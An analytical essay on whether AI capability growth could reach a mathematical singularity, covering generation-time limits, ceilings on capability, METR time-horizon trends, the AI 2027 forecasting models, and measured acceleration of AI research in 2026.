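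So the generation time matters well before anything approaches infinity. But it can fall, and AI could help shorten it. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that each make training their successor slightly faster. If this could continue indefinitely with large enough speed-ups, the Zeno condition would hold. They don't suggest that it could, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

He thinks the same of other loops. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, a better way of training a model takes months, and a change to the software scaffold that tells a model how to proceed takes seconds. The short loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. If an AI system keeps rewriting its scaffold while the underlying model stays the same, the gains should soon run out. This is a judgement, but it would take something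 strange to make it wrong. A generation time of zero would mean designing, testing and installing an improvement instantly.

If each generation of AI takes at least some minimum time, growth speeds up and then settles into exponential growth. For example, suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, capability becomes infinite at month 120. With a minimum of one month, generations stop getting shorter after the 24th, at about month 110, when capability has grown about 17 million-fold. It then doubles every month, and by month 120 it has grown about 9 billion-fold.

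Ord considers this pattern plausible for AI. Growth would be exponential at human speed, then super-exponential while automation shortens the loop, then exponential again at a much faster rate at machine speed, before finally levelling off. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* describes the same bend between two exponentials. On a logarithmic chart, the bend is a curve joining two straight lines, and anyone who sees only the curve could easily fit a blow-up to it.

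### What would be going to infinity?

Models of software efficiency don't need to measure intelligence. Ord argues that models of intelligence itself do, and that this raises two problems. First, people disagree about which abilities count. The researcher François Chollet, for example, identifies intelligence with how efficiently a system learns new skills, which a long list of existing skills would not measure. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the ranking would not determine what number to assign to each.

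A model can blow up in one measure but not in another, because a narrow measure can go to infinity while a broader one stays finite. Plotting a measure on a logarithmic scale does not change its blow-up date.

A blow-up in computing efficiency could still leave an AI system worse than people at some things. A system with unlimited computing power could solve many problems, but much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer. Extra computing power might help much less in fields without such checks.

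The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which the evaluation group METR tracks, is another such measure. If it became infinite, AI would be perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work METR tests, for jobs of any length. That is possible in principle and would not require unlimited intelligence. Ord doubts that it would drive generation times towards zero, because task length measures how long a system can keep working, not how fast it works.

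### Ceilings

Capability may also have an upper limit. Even a perfect reasoner could not deduce everything without experiments or forecast a chaotic system far ahead. Ord lists several lower limits that an explosion might hit first, such as the best possible silicon chip, the best neural network that can run on it, and the information in the training data. An explosion might also stall early because of a flaw in the AI system that started it. It could therefore end far below the limits of intelligence, and two explosions could end at different levels. The power-law equations include no such limits, so in them diminishing returns can slow growth but never stop it.

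Ord models a ceiling by subtracting a term that is tiny at first and later cancels the growth. Take

dA/dt = A² − A⁴/10¹²,

with A starting at 1 and time in years. Without the last term, A blows up in exactly one year. With it, A levels off at a million. The subtracted term is only 1% of the growth when A reaches 100,000, about five minutes before the blow-up date. The simple equation is therefore accurate for a 100,000-fold increase and for almost the whole year, and then wrong about everything after that.

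A blow-up can be a useful approximation even if no one expects an actual infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field does, and quotes Kurzweil's objection to getting "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include a maximum software efficiency in their model. The size of the explosion depends on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further research and how far software is from that maximum. They estimate a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year.

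Ord's theorem supports the view that the blow-up is an artefact of smooth equations. A ceiling on capability removes only the end of the curve. Adding generation times can change the curve much earlier, and it removes the blow-up even without a ceiling. On this view, strong feedback normally produces super-exponential growth without a blow-up, whereas smooth equations produce such growth only in a narrow range just above an exponential.

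The two views conflict only when the predicted doubling time is shorter than the generation time. If software has room for only a few more doublings, it could reach its ceiling before the steps between generations matter. If it has room for a million-fold improvement and a generation still takes months, the steps would matter first, and a smooth equation with a blow-up would predict the large increases too early. Telling which case applies requires estimates of the ceiling and the minimum generation time, both of which are very uncertain.

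Growth data can't show whether growth will blow up, because returns that hold over the range we can measure may change later. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

A forecast of very rapid change doesn't need a blow-up. Compressing three years of progress into one takes a threefold speed-up. If automation made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the progress curve would keep its shape, and each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress. Ord warns that such a speed-up alone could be dangerous, because safety research and the rest of society might not speed up with it.

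## What current AI trend forecasts assume

In most published AI forecasts, the forecaster extends the trend of a quantity measured over several years to find the date when it reaches some level, without starting from equations for research that speeds itself up. Such a forecast contains a singularity only if the extended curve has one, and the best-known trends have none.

### The trends people quote

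The evaluation group METR publishes the most quoted AI trend forecast. It pays skilled people to do well-specified software tasks, records how long they take, and finds the task length at which a given AI model would succeed half the time. This length is the model's "50% time horizon". According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon means that the AI has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, not that the AI works for two hours.

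When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the time horizon's doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, and among models released since 2023 it was 131 days. In November METR added tasks that would take people far longer, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

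The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In 2024 it had estimated that the computation used to train the largest models was growing four- to five-fold a year. The second trend may now describe the best models less well. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes his colleague Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A reply on backslashN's Shortform (2026) points out that the largest models could still have used more.

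| Quantity | Change per year | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon, since 2019 | 3.6-fold rise | 196 days |
| 50% time horizon, since 2023 | 6.9-fold rise | 131 days |
| Cost of a given benchmark score | 13-fold fall | 3.2 months |
| Computation for the largest training runs (2024 estimate) | 4- to 5-fold rise | 5 to 6 months |

None of these trends has a blow-up date, even if it continues indefinitely. A cost that falls 13-fold every year never reaches zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, they will reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in autumn 2028, and 80,000 hours, a 40-year career, in summer 2030. With a doubling time of 196 days, the dates are early 2030 and late 2032.

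A growth rate can rise for years without a blow-up ahead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026, so it bends upward on a logarithmic chart. Todd attributes this to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic has been growing ten-fold a year and OpenAI three- to four-fold.

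Suppose one company starts with ten times the revenue of another and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the smaller one grows ten-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, then 4.9-fold, 6.4-fold, 8.0-fold and 9.2-fold. Both companies are growing exponentially, and the total can never grow more than ten-fold a year, but anyone who saw only the total might fit a hyperbola to it.

### The curve behind "AI 2027"

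The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. One of the forecasting models behind it extrapolated METR's time horizon, with substantial weight on a case in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

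If each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, the formula has a finite-time blow-up at D/(1 − q), where D is the first doubling time and q is the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the blow-up comes at month 40 when doubling times shrink by 10% each time, and at month 80 when they shrink by 5%.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Growth after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Blow-up |
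|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 415-fold | 3.8 million-fold | month 40 |
| 5% | 9-fold | 124-fold | 3,200-fold | month 80 |
| 1% | 8.2-fold | 71-fold | 670-fold | month 400 |
| 0% | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold | never |

The date therefore depends almost entirely on how much each doubling time shrinks, which is very hard to measure. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 months under one assumption and 3.8 under the other. That six-day difference is hard to detect because AI companies release their leading models weeks or months apart.

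The blogger titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025. One objection was that the upward-bending curve reached infinity within a few years almost regardless of the starting horizon. This is true of the 10% curve, which completes ten doublings by month 26 and twenty by month 35. Starting from a horizon 1,000 times shorter adds about ten doublings, which delays the result by only nine months, compared with 40 months on a plain exponential. A forecast that barely depends on the present state of AI depends mostly on the assumed curve, and titotal thought the authors had given little evidence for theirs.

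Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted several of the technical criticisms and corrected the model, but still expected the trend to bend upward. There is a decent argument for that. An AI that could do everything a person can, at any length, would have no finite time horizon, so the horizon must go to infinity before such an AI exists. The argument doesn't establish when the doubling times start to shrink or how fast they do, and the date depends on both.

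The group released a new model in December 2025 that ties the time horizon to "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Changing only the assumption about shrinking doublings can move the forecast date from 2028 to 2050.

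By August 2026 the modellers were dissatisfied with this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend, and so make vastly different predictions. They were also unsure whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

Their preferred replacement is the speed-up AI gives software engineers. In the simplest version, they assume that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) has a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a threshold of 20 for the Automated Coder. The extra speed then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months.

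This is an ordinary exponential with a threshold and no blow-up. Lifland and colleagues do expect the speed-up to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but they think this matters much less than it did for the time horizon. The main difficulty is now the starting value. METR measured a speed-up between 1.04 and 1.2, which it thinks is too low, while an internal survey at Anthropic in April gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 makes the extra speed a fifth as large and moves the date about a year later.

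### Why the data rarely settle it

If two quantities both start out growing at 10% a year, with growth exponents of 1 and 1.1, only the second blows up. After ten years the first has grown 2.72-fold and the second 2.87-fold, a gap of less than 6%. The gap is 26% after 20 years, and after 50 years the second quantity is about seven times the first. For comparison, the typical error in von Foerster's fit to world population was 7%.

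AI trends grow much faster than 10% a year, so their curves separate sooner, but the measurements are also much rougher. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written while Cotra worked at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At one doubling every four months, that 12-fold range covers more than a year of progress.

Three of METR's estimates show how little this leaves to go on. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds, GPT-4, from March 2023, about five minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, about 12 hours. The horizon thus doubled about seven times in the first 49 months and another seven times in the next 35. Two quite different curves fit:

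- The doubling time fell once, around 2023, from seven months to five, and has been constant since. This curve never blows up.
- Each doubling has taken about 5% less time than the one before. This curve blows up in 2032.

In February 2028 the second curve would be only four or five times as high as the first, well within the width of that one interval. Three points are too few to distinguish the curves, and the full set of estimates doesn't settle the question either. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Those figures could come from a steadily shrinking doubling time or from a switch to a faster exponential partway through 2024.

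METR compared curves on models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This is good evidence against a sharp bend before then. It does not rule out the second curve above, which also blows up but has an r of only about 1.07, and so bends far less than a plain hyperbola, with r = 2. METR declined to fit an S-curve because small differences in early data lead to very different ceilings.

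The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are ten-fold increases. An AI that improved at a steady rate would move quickly through the first range and then appear to slow down, so the bends in a chart of time horizons partly reflect which tasks take people longer.

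Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people matter less for the shape of the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in these estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but multiplying an exponential by a constant only shifts it in time, here by about five months at recent rates. The curve could still bend if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would look shorter than they are and the later doublings would look slower.

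Benchmark scores are even less suited to detecting a blow-up in ability, because they stop at 100% and a blow-up would look much like ordinary saturation. Time horizons avoid this cap only as long as the test contains tasks that the AI fails. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026. If a model solved every task, the fitted horizon would be infinite because the test lacked harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also states in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

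Epoch AI tried fitting many curves to test whether AI progress has accelerated. Across three measures of capability, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one, with progress two to three times as fast, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But several upward-bending curves also fit each measure well on its own, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate, and a fourth measure showed no acceleration.

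### The acceleration of 2026

The strongest evidence of a recent speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data.

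The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

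The feedback in Good's argument is probably now large enough to measure, which matters more than any fitted curve. This doesn't show that the growth is hyperbolic, because a shift from one exponential to another would also produce a single change in growth rate.

Analysts disagree even about the form of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the points well. Outsiders can do little to settle this, since Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative,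 and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to a logarithmic measure of this loss, with a break in February 2026. The measure fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast.

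That is a kink, and there are too few models after it to show whether the second line is itself bending. Loss also has a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly, so it cannot go to infinity however fast models improve. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own curve. According to 机器之心, it includes three unreleased models, and the latest, from November, shows a marked drop in loss. He also notes that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Pretraining loss would therefore miss much of the recent progress in those skills.

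Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lifland and his co-authors took METR's figures to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November, and in one run of their model they also assumed a 1.2-fold speedup in May. On those figures, the extra speed would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 times the old pace in six months. If it kept multiplying by 3.5 every six months, progress would be nearly ten times its old pace by November 2027, but the pace would still be finite on every date.

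The 1.7-fold figure surprised the modellers, whose most aggressive forecast in August had given it a probability below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by moving their forecasts sharply earlier. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They reached this by several routes:

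| Method | Curve | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Recent gains in AI's research judgement continue at the same pace | straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | continued trend | late 2027 |
| Speed-up that employees report | exponential | mid-2028 |
| Full model with feedback, matched to the 1.7-fold estimate | accelerating | February 2027 |

A straight line and a self-reinforcing model give dates only about half a year apart because the threshold is close, so the forecast for 2027 doesn't depend on a singularity. But the group's forecast for what happens after the threshold, a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, depends heavily on the feedback continuing.

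### Questions to put to a forecast

The conclusion of a "singularity" forecast can change completely depending on which quantity is assumed to be growing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 20 months of progress at recent rates. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply, which is a bigger problem for them than a constant gap would be.

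Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models in November to design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November the group thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the same scenario.

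The easiest way to tell which curve a forecaster has drawn is to check the doubling time. If it stays constant, the curve is an exponential and has no special date. If it shrinks, the relevant questions are how much it shrinks each time, how that was measured, and how far the date moves if the shrinkage is halved. If the doubling time has fallen only once, the trend may be two successive exponentials, with no blow-up.

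Forecasts also assume a threshold, and the choice matters most when the trend is a plain exponential, as in Kurzweil's forecast of 2045. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that brings the date forward by about six months. He may have good reason for the change, but it is a judgement about what a coder needs, which can't be derived from the trend.

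Finally, a forecast with a blow-up date needs an account of what stops the growth, because something must intervene before that date. The August version of the AI Futures model partly provides one by including the time needed to train a new AI model before anyone can benefit from better software, which makes very fast take-offs less likely. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

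People can also decide to stop the trend, as couples who wanted fewer children ended the hyperbolic growth of population. Lifland and his co-authors make their 2027 date conditional on nobody deliberately slowing progress by a substantial amount. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on measures such as pretraining loss, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures of this kind but says loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.
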